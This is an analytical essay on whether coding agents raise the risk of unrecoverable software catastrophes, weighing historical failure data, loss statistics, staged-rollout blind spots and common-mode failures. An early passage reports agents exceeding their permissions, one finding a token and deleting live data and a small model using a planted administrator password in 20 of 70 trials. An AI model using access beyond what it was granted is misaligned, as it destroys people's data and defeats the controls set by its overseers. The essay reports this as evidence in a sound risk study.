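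Undo features built into coding tools have a worse record than outside copies. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) found 128 public reports of people using the recovery features of agent tools on real work. Recovery was complete in 19, partial in 54, unsuccessful in 45 and unclear in the rest. Rollback fully succeeded in one of 15 reports. One user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own work that they had not committed to Git. Hapuarachchi warns that these numbers are not a failure rate, because most come from bug reports, which people file when something goes wrong. None of the 38 working tools in the study could reverse an agent's completed actions in outside systems, such as a payment.

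It is also hard to say what an agent cannot reach. PocketOS never meant its agent to be able to delete live data, but the agent found a token that let it do so. Kaya and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they restricted their agents' permissions and left an administrator's password in a database table. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it found it. The backup therefore has to be behind a login that isn't stored anywhere the agent can read. Even that is not enough if the backup doesn't work, as TV4 discovered.

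### What the sceptic can take from the record

These accidents support the sceptic's view on scale, since each affected one user, one company and its customers, or one service. The worst permanent losses were a developer's files and an edited television season, well short of an unrecoverable catastrophe. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved many agents, but it was an intrusion rather than an accident of this kind.

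We can learn much less from these cases about failures in many places at once, because none of them involved one. Wang and colleagues give some reason to think that agents at different firms could make the same mistake. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents and ran five current models from four companies on them. The models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard. This doesn't show that the mistakes would happen together, which would require many firms to have the same hazard in place and their agents to meet it within a few days of each other.

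The recoveries also depended on people outside the affected company. Grigorev needed AWS support, and Crane needed Railway. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within days, and Railway's chief executive handled the case himself. If a thousand of Railway's customers had lost their volumes on the same Friday, the off-site backups might all have survived, but most of them would have waited more than two days for their data unless Railway could automate the restoration.

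## What does the absence of an unrecoverable software catastrophe show?

Coding agents are too new to have much of a track record, so sceptics also rely on the record of software in general. Software has run banks, airports and hospitals for decades and has failed constantly, yet no failure has become an unrecoverable catastrophe. Nearly all of these failures happened before coding agents existed, and none of the writers discussed here blames AI for them.

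### Decades of warnings

The sceptics can cite even Charles Perrow, the sociologist best known for arguing that complex, tightly linked systems will inevitably have accidents. Perrow (2008) began *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* by observing that software failures had not yet had catastrophic consequences for society. He relied on a count by the Canadian researchers Rahman, Beznosov and Marti of 347 failures that affected critical infrastructure between 1994 and 2005. About three-quarters involved software, and most were accidents rather than attacks. The failures disrupted airports, hospitals and banks and shut down parts of government, but killed few people.

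Perrow did not expect this to last. He guessed that a software failure killing 1,000 people or more might be five or ten years away, and he repeated the guess in the published version, *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2011). Ten years from publication was 2021. The best-known fatal case since he wrote, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, killed 346 people.

One software failure may have passed Perrow's threshold with hardly anyone noticing. In autumn 2020 a spreadsheet error at Public Health England kept nearly 16,000 positive Covid tests out of contact tracing for several days. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber estimated that the delay led to at least 1,500 additional deaths. But this is a single statistical estimate, and 1,500 deaths during an epidemic are far from the collapse of a society. On the whole, events since 2008 favour the sceptics, because people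 now depend on software far more and the disaster Perrow feared has not clearly happened.

The policy analyst James Lewis made a similar argument about deliberate attacks in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He counted an event as a catastrophe only if it had a "damaging mass effect, including casualties and destruction", and found none in the 25 years that people had been predicting one.

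Lewis argued that most attackers lack the skill, and that the states that have it fear retaliation. He also argued that modern economies are harder to damage than they look, because people work around the damage and repair it quickly. He compared this with the Second World War, when planners expected bombing to destroy civilian morale and industrial production, but production recovered.

Only the argument about repair applies fully to coding agents. Fear of retaliation can't deter an accident. But nobody chooses the most harmful targets in an accident, so it should be less dangerous than a skilled attack of the same size.

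The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko noted in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010) that computer security had looked like a crisis for 30 years while the world did rather well. He argued that the predicted disasters hadn't happened because people connect computers to slower checks in the physical world. For example, electronic voting machines are insecure, but officials can audit them if the machines also produce a paper record. Anyone can forge a signature on a fax, but one forged fax seldom does serious harm, because a business deal also involves meetings, phone calls and bank transfers.

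In a 2019 interview with the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Odlyzko said there would "surely" be a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", and that innocent mistakes can also cause disasters. He concluded that governments should concentrate on resilience, and that every organisation should keep regular backups that are hard to corrupt. His view is close to the recoverability argument because he expects societies to recover from a large failure if they prepare for one.

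### Johansmeyer's loss data

In *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024), Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher, defines a cyber catastrophe as an event that hit a significant number of victims and cost at least $800 million, adjusted for inflation. This excludes a huge loss at a single company. He found 21 such events since 1998, with total losses of $310.4 billion. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion from 1998 to 2021, nearly 14 times as much.

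Johansmeyer has updated the figures several times. *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (Johansmeyer, 2025) added four events from 2023 and 2024 that together cost $8–10 billion. The most detailed version, *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), lists 24 events up to 2024, with total losses of about $356 billion in 2025 dollars. That is only slightly more than the $320 billion he says natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. His slides for a January 2026 talk, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026), put natural disaster losses for 2024 at $635.8 billion without explaining the difference, but the sceptic's point holds with either figure.

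Johansmeyer attributes the gap mainly to reversibility, meaning how easily people can undo the damage. In 2015 a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid cut off 230,000 people for up to six hours. In 2021 Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week, because crews had to reach and replace over 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers that the storm had destroyed.

This explanation is plausible, but the loss totals do not test it. Natural disasters could cost more because they destroy expensive buildings, however long the repairs take. The comparison also overstates the gap, because the natural-disaster total isn't limited to events above $800 million. All but one of Johansmeyer's 24 events were attacks, such as worms and ransomware; the exception was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The data therefore provide little direct evidence about accidents, which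 are the concern with coding agents.

Johansmeyer admits that the underlying estimates are also poor. He collected 93 estimates from 20 sources, several of them popular lists of the "worst viruses". Estimates for the NotPetya attack range from $3 billion to $57 billion. His figures for several of the largest events depend on Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. He argues that such sources have a commercial reason to exaggerate, so the real losses may be smaller still. Smaller losses would support the sceptic's case, although a total in dollars leaves out deaths.

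Lewis counts no catastrophes and Johansmeyer counts 24 because they define the word differently. Johansmeyer uses the insurance industry's definition, under which most catastrophes are fairly small, and warns that "catastrophe is not calamity". An unrecoverable catastrophe is closer to Lewis's definition, though it also includes the lasting loss of an essential service without physical destruction. None of the 24 events Johansmeyer counts meets that standard.

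### What zero events can rule out

Lewis's 25 years without a catastrophe have now become about 30. Suppose that the chance of an unrecoverable software catastrophe is the same number, *p*, every year, and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through 30 is (1 − *p*)³⁰. If *p* were high, 30 safe years would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians often treat anything less likely than 5% as too lucky to believe, so the highest believable *p* comes from

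(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

Thirty years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual risk of almost 10%. At that rate, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within seven years.

The 9.5% is an upper limit, and the real risk could be far lower. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule for someone who starts out knowing nothing about *p*, gives a best estimate of 1/32, or about 3% a year. Someone with good engineering reasons to expect a tiny risk would end up with a lower estimate, but that estimate would rest mostly on those reasons, because 30 years is too short a period to distinguish a small risk from a tiny one. With a risk of 1% a year, there would still be a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without an unrecoverable catastrophe. Ruling out a 1% risk in the same way would take about 300 years without one.

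### Counting the failures that stopped short

The sceptics' better reply is that the past 30 years included hundreds of large software failures, and none became a catastrophe, although each could have. They argue that this is stronger evidence than 30 years without large failures would be.

The same calculation works for incidents. If none of *N* incidents escalates, the upper limit on the chance that any one escalates is about 3/*N*. For Perrow's 347 infrastructure failures, that limit is 0.9%, which sounds much more reassuring than 9.5%.

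But those failures happened at a rate of about 29 a year, and 29 chances of 0.9% add up to a yearly limit of about 25%. This is worse than before, because the Canadian count covers only 12 years. The number of incidents always cancels out. If *N* incidents happen in *T* years, the yearly limit is

(3/*N*) × (*N*/*T*) = 3/*T*.

Counting incidents therefore doesn't tighten the limit on yearly risk, but it helps predict how that risk would change. If coding agents doubled the number of large failures and each was as likely to escalate as before, the yearly risk would double.

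To make a stronger case, the sceptic has to use the size of past failures. If even the worst fell far short of catastrophe, that seems to be evidence that something limits how bad they get. The strength of this evidence depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

### Heavy tails

Human height varies so little that we can learn nearly everything about its limits from a few hundred measurements. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult. Individual wealth, by contrast, has a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are rare but much more common than the ordinary cases suggest. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the security researcher Dan Geer argues that cyber losses also have a heavy tail, because systems that look separate depend on the same things in ways nobody has recognised. The average of a heavy-tailed quantity depends almost entirely on the extremes.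 In Johansmeyer's data, the computer worms SoBig and MyDoom account for about 41% of all losses since 1998.

A simple model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Ten of Johansmeyer's events cost more than $10 billion. For events of that size, the model gives the chance that a loss exceeds *x* billion dollars as

(10/*x*)^α,

where α, the tail exponent, sets how fast large losses become rare. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. If α is 2, it is a hundred times as rare. Johansmeyer does not fit such a curve himself, but his figures can show how much depends on α. The table gives the number of losses above each size that the model predicts among ten events.

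| | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | Johansmeyer's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses above $20 billion | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Losses above $50 billion | 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Losses above $100 billion | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average wait for a $1 trillion loss | 270 years | 2,700 years | 27,000 years | None in 27 years |

An exponent of 1 fits the data best, but ten events are too few to rule out 1.5. The two losses above $50 billion are SoBig and MyDoom, and both figures depend on estimates by Mi2g. If those estimates were double the true losses, an exponent of 1.5 would fit about as well as 1. Small differences in doubtful estimates from 20 years ago can change the expected wait by a factor of ten. A trillion-dollar loss is also only a stand-in for an unrecoverable catastrophe, since a society can lose a great deal of money and recover.

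The example weakens one of Johansmeyer's arguments against a scenario published by the insurance market Lloyd's of London, in which a cyberattack costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer finds the scenario hard to believe, partly because the loss would be more than ten times all the losses from cyber catastrophes in the previous 25 years. That would be a strong objection if losses had a narrow range. With a heavy tail, the next record can be many times larger than the last one, and a short history will usually not include the worst possible event.

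The sceptic has two good answers. The first is that large losses have nearly stopped. Nine of the ten events above $10 billion had happened by 2008, and the tenth was NotPetya in 2017. If that lower rate lasts, every waiting time in the table becomes about six times longer. Johansmeyer thinks losses fell as security matured, though he calls for more research on the reasons.

The other answer is that the cost of cyber events may have an upper limit. Johansmeyer suggests that the speed of repair has created one. If engineers can always restore software within days, an outage can't do months of damage, so losses might follow the curve up to $100 billion and go no further.

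Much of the disagreement is about this upper limit, which depends on repairs being quick. In a 2025 survey described in ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests*, experts estimated that losing its main cloud provider for one day could cost an organisation about 1% of its annual revenue. Half of them thought a five-day outage would cost at least seven times as much. The respondents did not think long outages were likely, but if losses grow faster than the length of an outage, anything that delays repair also raises the limit. Loss statistics can't show whether repairs would stay quick in a failure unlike any so far. That depends on premises 2, 3 and 4 of the recoverability argument (surviving copies, working tools and enough people).

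### Do coding agents change the odds?

The calculations so far assume that the future resembles the past. Critics can reply that the record comes from a time when people wrote the software, reviewed it and ran most of the commands, and that agents are changing all three. If the relevant period began when agents came into wide use, in about 2025, we have roughly two years of data instead of 30. The same formula then allows a yearly risk of up to 78%. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but two years without a catastrophe are too few to rule it out.

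The sceptic can answer that computing kept changing throughout this record, with the arrival of the web, smartphones and cloud computing. People warned of disaster throughout, and Odlyzko pointed out in 2010 that the warnings had been much the same for 30 years. By Johansmeyer's count, losses were worst early on and shrank as the world became more dependent on computers. The safeguards survived those changes, so they may well survive another.

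Agents could still be different. Odlyzko argued that we have stayed safe because society contains dangerous technologies by slowing them down. That works only while people are willing to wait, and companies use agents largely because they are fast. Even Microsoft, which slowed its configuration releases after the Azure Front Door outage, began speeding them up again within months. Responding to a later essay by Odlyzko, Schneier (2019) accepted in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* that things had gone well so far, but feared that autonomous computers able to act in the physical world would make security "a matter of life and death".

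This objection is among the easiest to test. A company could compare changes made by agents with similar changes made by people on how often they fail, how many users the failures affect and how long repairs take. Many companies already have this information in their Git histories and incident reviews. If agents caused more small failures but no more large ones, the old record would remain a fair guide. If a higher share of agents' failures were large or slow to repair, companies would have reason to distrust that record long before any catastrophe.

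Ringland and Steinmueller (2025), in *Is Catastrophic Software Failure a Black Swan?*, use the writer Nassim Taleb's example of a turkey to warn against complacency. The farmer looks after the turkey well, so it has every reason to feel safe until it is killed for Thanksgiving. The comparison is a good objection to a sceptic who relies only on the lack of a catastrophe so far. A sceptic who can also explain why failures have stayed small, by pointing to rollback and backups, knows more than the turkey did, but that explanation has to hold for coding agents as well.

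### Were past failures less connected?

Another objection is that past failures were too isolated to show what would happen if thousands of organisations failed together. Perrow considered an early version of this problem when he asked why faults in Microsoft's software hadn't done much more damage, since the company supplied about 90% of operating systems at the time. He answered that the operating system was only one part of each computer's setup. Users had millions of different combinations of security software, networks and servers, so a worm that infected millions of machines still missed most of them. He called this an "inescapable modularity".

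If many organisations let the same few models write and run their software, some of that variety could disappear. The models might make the same mistakes in organisations that share no supplier or code. But agents also make custom programs cheaper to write, so fewer organisations might depend on the same shared code. It isn't clear which effect will be larger.

Some past software failures have spread widely. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected computers in about 150 countries, and NotPetya reached at least 65, yet Johansmeyer puts their losses at only about $5 billion and $13 billion in 2025 dollars. These cases are good evidence that a failure can reach much of the world without lasting damage to society. They are weaker evidence about failures that spread as far and take months to repair, because neither attack disabled a whole country's essential services for that long.

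Researchers could measure part of this by giving several models the same risky tasks and counting how often they make the same mistake, as Wang and colleagues have started to do with reported incidents. Regulators could also ask hospitals, banks and water companies which models they depend on. The chance of the mistakes happening in the same week would be harder to measure, because it depends on what the organisations are doing at the time.

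### Missing failures and near misses

The record might also make software look safer than it is, because many failures go unreported (80%, by an estimate Perrow cites). This matters less than it seems because the missing failures are probably small ones that companies kept quiet, and adding them would lower the share of incidents that escalate. Even an unrecoverable software catastrophe that killed a great many people could leave plenty of witnesses to record it.

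Deaths that nobody connects to software are a bigger problem. Lewis's 2020 claim that no one had ever died from a cyberattack is very hard to check, because if a hospital's computers fail and a patient gets treatment too late, the death certificate will usually name the illness. The English Covid error shows how deaths from a software failure can disappear into a larger total. Researchers can look for such deaths by comparing death rates in places that a failure affected with rates in similar places that it missed, which is roughly how Fetzer and Graeber made their estimate. If researchers did this after every large hospital outage, we would have a much better idea of whether the count is close to zero.

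Near misses are the hardest evidence to interpret, because the two sides see the same event differently. The insurer Allianz (2026) describes both the CrowdStrike outage and an Amazon Web Services failure of October 2025 as near misses, while a sceptic would call them successful recoveries. Which description is right depends on whether a safeguard stopped the harm from growing or people were lucky.

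Perrow describes a 1991 accident that involved some of each. It began with electrical equipment rather than software. The telephone company AT&T tried to switch a New York site to its own generators, but a wrongly set relay prevented them from supplying power. Batteries took over, and nobody noticed until they were nearly flat, about six hours later. The three employees who should have been watching were at a class about a new alarm system. When the batteries ran out, the region's air traffic controllers lost contact with every pilot under their control.

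No aircraft crashed. Pilots switched frequencies until they reached a control centre that could answer them, and they could land at other airports. Those safeguards would probably work again. Pilots can also avoid one another by sight, but only in daylight and good weather. To decide how close this came to a crash, an investigator would have to judge what would have happened on a foggy night. Incident reviews could routinely include such questions, but the answers would be estimates, and a sceptic and a critic could reasonably give different ones.

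## Which defects pass a staged rollout and fail later?

A canary tests new code only on the requests that reach it. If none of those requests triggers a defect, the canary looks healthy and the rollout continues until every server has the defect. The fraction exposed in the earlier harm bound is then 1, the same as without a staged rollout.

### The chance that a canary misses a defect

Suppose a defect fires on any one request with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one request misses it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* requests to the canary miss it is

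(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the clinic booking app handles 20 million requests a day, a canary with 1% of the traffic gets 200,000 of them.

| How often the defect fires | Chance that 200,000 requests miss it | Failures per day after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost zero | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14% | 200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 82% | 20 |
| 1 in 10 million | 98% | 2 |

The canary would need about 30 million requests, or 150 days of traffic, to have a 95% chance of triggering the one-in-10-million defect at least once.

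These figures overstate what the canary catches, because somebody also has to notice the failure. If 0.1% of requests fail even without the defect, the canary has about 200 such failures a day, with a standard deviation of about 14. A defect that fires once in 100,000 requests adds two. Microsoft's Gandalf system uses a threshold of four standard deviations. To reach it, the defect would have to add about 57 failures a day, or fire once in roughly 3,500 requests. A crash with an unfamiliar error message would stand out sooner.

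A defect that keeps failing two requests a day is a nuisance that the sceptic can ignore. The dangerous defects are those whose *p* rises after the rollout. If the triggering condition never occurs during the rollout, *p* is zero for every canary request, and the rollout will miss the defect however large *n* is. When the condition occurs later, *p* may jump close to 1 on every server at about the same time.

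### Microsoft 365, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. Microsoft said the next day that the failure was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" (post reproduced in *What caused massive Microsoft outage?*, 2026).

Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, explained the cause of the outage in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026). The defect was in a fix for the company's gateway servers, which sit between users and many Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft began deploying the fix in July, in stages over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Load tests missed it because the test labs mostly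 used weaker machines with fewer cores and had different traffic from production.

The fault was lock contention, which iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* describes as many tasks queueing for the same shared resource. A lock lets only one task at a time use a resource, such as a list of open connections, so that tasks don't overwrite each other's changes. Extra cores let a server run more tasks at once, but they all still have to wait for the same lock.

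Queues of this kind give little warning. In a simple textbook model with random arrivals, the average delay is

*s* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *s* is the average time a task holds the lock and *ρ* is the share of the lock's capacity in use. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a task holds the lock for one millisecond, so that the lock can serve 1,000 tasks a second. At 500 tasks a second the average delay is 2 milliseconds, at 900 it is 10, and at 990 it is 100. Above 1,000 the queue grows until the server runs out of memory or stops responding. A canary at half load would look fine.

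Several things pushed Microsoft's servers towards that limit on the same day. The company runs two gateway systems so that services can move between them in an emergency. According to El Cronista (2026), an automated system moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway used by Exchange Online at 01:07 UTC. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already offline because of an unrelated problem. Lamanna said the gateway had enough spare capacity to absorb that loss on its own, although each remaining server had to handle about 16% more traffic. Over the following hours, a few servers began to fail in some regions, and then the load peaked during the American working day.

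When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system sent its users to healthy ones, as designed. This raised the load on the healthy servers and made them more likely to hit the same defect. If 80% of the servers in a group fail, the rest get five times as much traffic. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. El Cronista limits that figure to North America, but Lamanna's statement does not. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure but didn't, because of what Lamanna called a separate issue. According to Mint (2026), users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems within an hour.

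Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* and El Cronista describe the timeline in Microsoft's reports, given here in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 16:20 | Engineers receive a high-priority alert about Exchange Online |
| 19:20 | They realise that the load is high because servers are missing, not because users have arrived |
| 22:00 | Restarts and attempts to bypass faulty components have not worked |
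| 13 November, 00:30 | They find that competing processes are blocking connections |
| 07:20 | They have reversed the July change on part of the gateway |
| 10:00 | The service begins to stabilise |
| 16:10 | The main disruption ends, after 23 hours and 50 minutes |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Engineers took about eight hours to diagnose the problem, nearly seven more to reverse the change on the first part of the gateway, and almost nine more to end the disruption.

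The ordinary rollback tools and feature flags could not quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. Installing it was also slow, because they had to take each server out of service, restart it from its frozen state, install the update, restart it again and put it back. Repairing one server at a time would probably have achieved little, because waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed returning servers. Engineers therefore repaired servers in large groups, sometimes more than half a region at once. Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for a failure this widespread.

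Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint recovered earlier than Exchange Online because they could move to the other gateway and it could not. This is good evidence for keeping a second system that runs different software, though moving Teams traffic between the two gateways had also helped start the outage.

### What the outage cost

The consultancy Anderson Economic Group made a rough estimate of $7 billion in losses, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) puts US losses from the Microsoft outage and other recent outages combined at more than $6 billion. If Anderson's estimate is right, the outage cost more than Johansmeyer estimates the WannaCry attack did.

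Insurers will probably pay for little of it. Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage* reports that the risk-modelling firm CyberCube expected insured losses below $100 million, with an upper bound of $350 million. Howard (2026) collects other estimates in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*. The highest is $700 million, a tenth of the Anderson figure.

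Hospitals in Britain also cancelled some operations, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including for cancer.

No email was lost, according to *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026), Windows Central's account of Microsoft's full report. Messages waited in queues and arrived late. Exchange Online normally keeps retrying a message for 24 hours, and the main disruption lasted ten minutes less than that. Microsoft extended the retry window to 48 hours during the outage. Without the extension, some messages might have expired while the backlog cleared, and their senders would have had to send them again.

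The sceptic can fairly count this as a recovery. A defect reached a worldwide service and the usual rollback failed, yet no permanent loss of data was reported. But recovery took a full day, even though the company was well staffed and was repairing its own servers.

Load had exposed hidden faults at Microsoft before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reveals Causes of Global MFA Outage* describes how the service that runs a second login check failed for 14 hours in 2018. After a code update finished rolling out, heavy traffic slowed one part of the service. The delay triggered a second defect, which triggered a third that nobody had known about. Servers ran out of resources while the monitoring showed them as healthy. Microsoft promised to review its testing, monitoring and containment of failures. The 2026 outage, in a different system, shows how hard it is to keep those promises across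 a whole company.

### Defects that wait for data or a date

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 had a simpler trigger. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added a check two weeks earlier to Service Control, the system that decides whether a customer's request is authorised and within its limits. They released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when Service Control processed a certain kind of policy. No such policy existed yet, so the rollout never tested that part. The report does not mention AI as a cause.

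Google had rolled out Service Control's code in stages, but it didn't stage the data that activated the code. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region when it tried to read a missing value.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new code had an emergency off switch, which they finished rolling out about 40 minutes after the outage began. In the largest region, recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes, because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on. Some products had problems for longer.

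The contrast with Microsoft 365 matters for the sceptic's case. Both defects went undetected during a staged rollout, but a crash usually leaves a record of the line of code that failed. A server stuck in a queue leaves much vaguer evidence, and Microsoft's engineers spent hours treating the symptoms. So a hidden defect doesn't have to cause a long outage if the failure is obvious and engineers have kept a way to turn the code off.

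A date can also trigger a defect. Azure began to fail at midnight UTC on 29 February 2012 because the program that created its one-year security certificates calculated the expiry date by adding one to the year. This gave 29 February 2013, a date that doesn't exist. According to Microsoft's review of the outage (Laing, 2012), new virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) couldn't start without a certificate. After three failed attempts, the management software treated the physical server as broken and moved its virtual machines to other servers, where they failed again.

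Engineers found the defect in under three hours, and most of the service was back about 13 hours after the outage began. But in seven clusters they sent an emergency repair to every server at once, without the staged rollout that the original defect had passed. This caused a second failure, because the repair contained two incompatible parts and disconnected machines that had been working. The last of these clusters took until the next day to recover.

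A canary on 28 February would not have caught the leap-year defect, even with all of Azure's traffic, but a test with the clock set forward would have caught it in minutes. Date defects are in this respect the easiest to prepare for, since the date is known in advance. They are also among the worst if nobody prepares, because they can affect every organisation on the same day.

### Why delay weakens rollback

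Rollback is easiest when the faulty change is the latest one. Azure makes more than 300 deployments a day, so if a defect were found after a hundred days, more than 30,000 deployments would have followed it. Returning everything to its state before the faulty change would undo all of them, including security fixes. Engineers would instead have to remove only the faulty change, which may not work if later code relies on it.

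Delay also makes it harder to identify the change that caused a failure. Gandalf's scoring gives more weight to recent deployments, so a change from July would score low for a failure in November. Engineers, too, tend to look first at what changed that day. On 12 November they would have found two plausible causes, the Teams move and the missing capacity, and both had contributed.

Git's "bisect" command is a good tool for this problem. Engineers test the version in the middle of the history, see whether it has the fault, rule out half the changes, and repeat. Even with 30,000 changes, they would need only about 15 tests. But they have to be able to reproduce the fault each time. Microsoft's labs had weaker machines, so all 15 versions might have passed there, including those with the fault.

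Coding agents could make this worse or better. An engineer who wrote a change in July may still remember in November why it was risky. An agent's working session has usually ended by then, and if nobody read the code closely, no person remembers the risk. But an agent can quickly write down the purpose and risks of every change, which busy engineers often fail to do. Companies could require such notes now.

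### Would one model put the same defect in many organisations?

The cases so far involved one company's software. Coding agents could put the same hidden mistake into separate programs at thousands of organisations, because the same model wrote them.

Suppose a model often writes code that calculates "one year from today" by adding one to the year. Programs for insurance policies, prescriptions and parking permits at unrelated organisations would all work until 29 February 2028, and then many would fail within a day. If the mistake instead caused failures only under heavy load, each program would fail when its own traffic peaked, and the failures would be spread over months. A shared defect is therefore most dangerous when its trigger is also shared, such as a date or a change to a service that everyone uses.

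There is some evidence that models repeat mistakes. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) studied 16 models' recommendations of software packages that did not exist. The researchers took prompts that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times, and 43% of the invented names came back every time. Most such mistakes become apparent as soon as someone runs the code, so they aren't latent defects. But they show that different users asking similar questions can get the same error.

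Using different models may not provide much protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions were multiple choice, which produces some agreement by chance, and answering them is very different from writing a booking system. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents, in which models from four companies repeated reported mistakes, are another.

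People share blind spots as well. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. It is therefore more useful to compare model-written code with code by many different people, but we lack good data on how the two compare for latent defects. A study could ask several models and a few hundred programmers to write the same date, load and error-handling routines, then run them all under rare conditions and count the shared failures.

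Organisations already share defects through common software libraries. When a library has a fault, its maintainers publish one fix, and each organisation can search its systems for the library's name. Model-written copies of a mistake may differ in wording and have no name to search for. The first organisation to fail could describe the mistake publicly so that others could look for it, but if a date triggers the failure, they would have only hours. None of the accidents with coding agents described earlier happened this way, but the programs are young, and many of the dates and loads that could trigger their defects have yet to occur.

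### What defenders can do before the trigger arrives

Engineers can create rare conditions deliberately through fault injection, for example by switching off servers, delaying messages or supplying records with blank fields. A blank policy in a test system would have exposed Google's defect before the release. According to Google's report, a feature flag would also have exposed it, because engineers would have turned the new check on in a test environment first.

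Combinations of conditions are harder to test. Microsoft's outage needed the July code, the Teams traffic, the missing capacity and the daily peak. If engineers list 20 unusual conditions, there are 190 pairs to test, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four. They can't test them all, so they have to choose combinations that are likely or especially harmful. A failover during peak load with some servers missing is an obvious candidate, because failovers often happen when something else has already gone wrong.

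Load tests on current hardware would have had a good chance of finding the lock contention. The test machines should include the newest servers, and engineers should raise the traffic until something breaks, because a test that stops at the expected peak gives little information about how the system behaves just above it. Testing on the newest servers is expensive, since those are the ones a company most wants to use for customers, but a few racks cost little compared with a loss in the billions.

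Smaller failure zones limit the damage from defects that testing misses. If a company divides its servers into 20 sealed zones of equal size, an overload that starts in one can reach only 5% of users. Windows Central reports that Microsoft plans smaller zones, separate blocks of gateway capacity, and changes to how traffic moves after a failure. Microsoft already had barriers in November, but they failed. Engineers can check the new barriers by deliberately overloading one zone and confirming that its neighbours stay healthy.

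Zones don't protect against a defect triggered by a date, because the date arrives in all of them at once. To find such defects early, a company can run a test copy of its systems with the clock set a month ahead, which gives it a month to repair whatever breaks.

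## What if the failure also disables the recovery tools?

To roll back the clinic booking app, an engineer has to log in, check the monitoring, find the old version in the code repository, and start a deployment tool that sends it to the servers over the company's internal network. All of these steps depend on software. If the failure takes down the login service or the network, the old version still exists but the engineer can't install it. Backups have the same weakness if the only copy of the restore script is in a repository that has gone offline. In these common-mode failures, one cause disables both the system and the tools needed to restore it, so the third premise of the recoverability argument fails.

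Security measures often make recovery depend on other systems. In many organisations, engineers don't hold administrator rights permanently and must activate them when needed. On 22 December 2025, Microsoft's service for activating these rights was unreliable for some customers for more than ten hours. If one of those customers had had its own software failure during that time, its engineers might have been unable to get permission to repair it.

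### Why a second copy may add little safety

Suppose a system and its backup are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If the same cause always disables both, they are both down 1% of the time, or more than three and a half days a year.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Let *p* be the share of time that each system is down, and β the share of that downtime that comes from a cause common to all of them. Then *n* systems are all down together for about

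β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

of the time. The table uses *p* = 1%.

| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Two systems down together | Three systems down together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

When a tenth of the downtime has a common cause, adding a third system hardly helps. Halving that share, β, would help much more, so engineers need to know what their backups share with the original.

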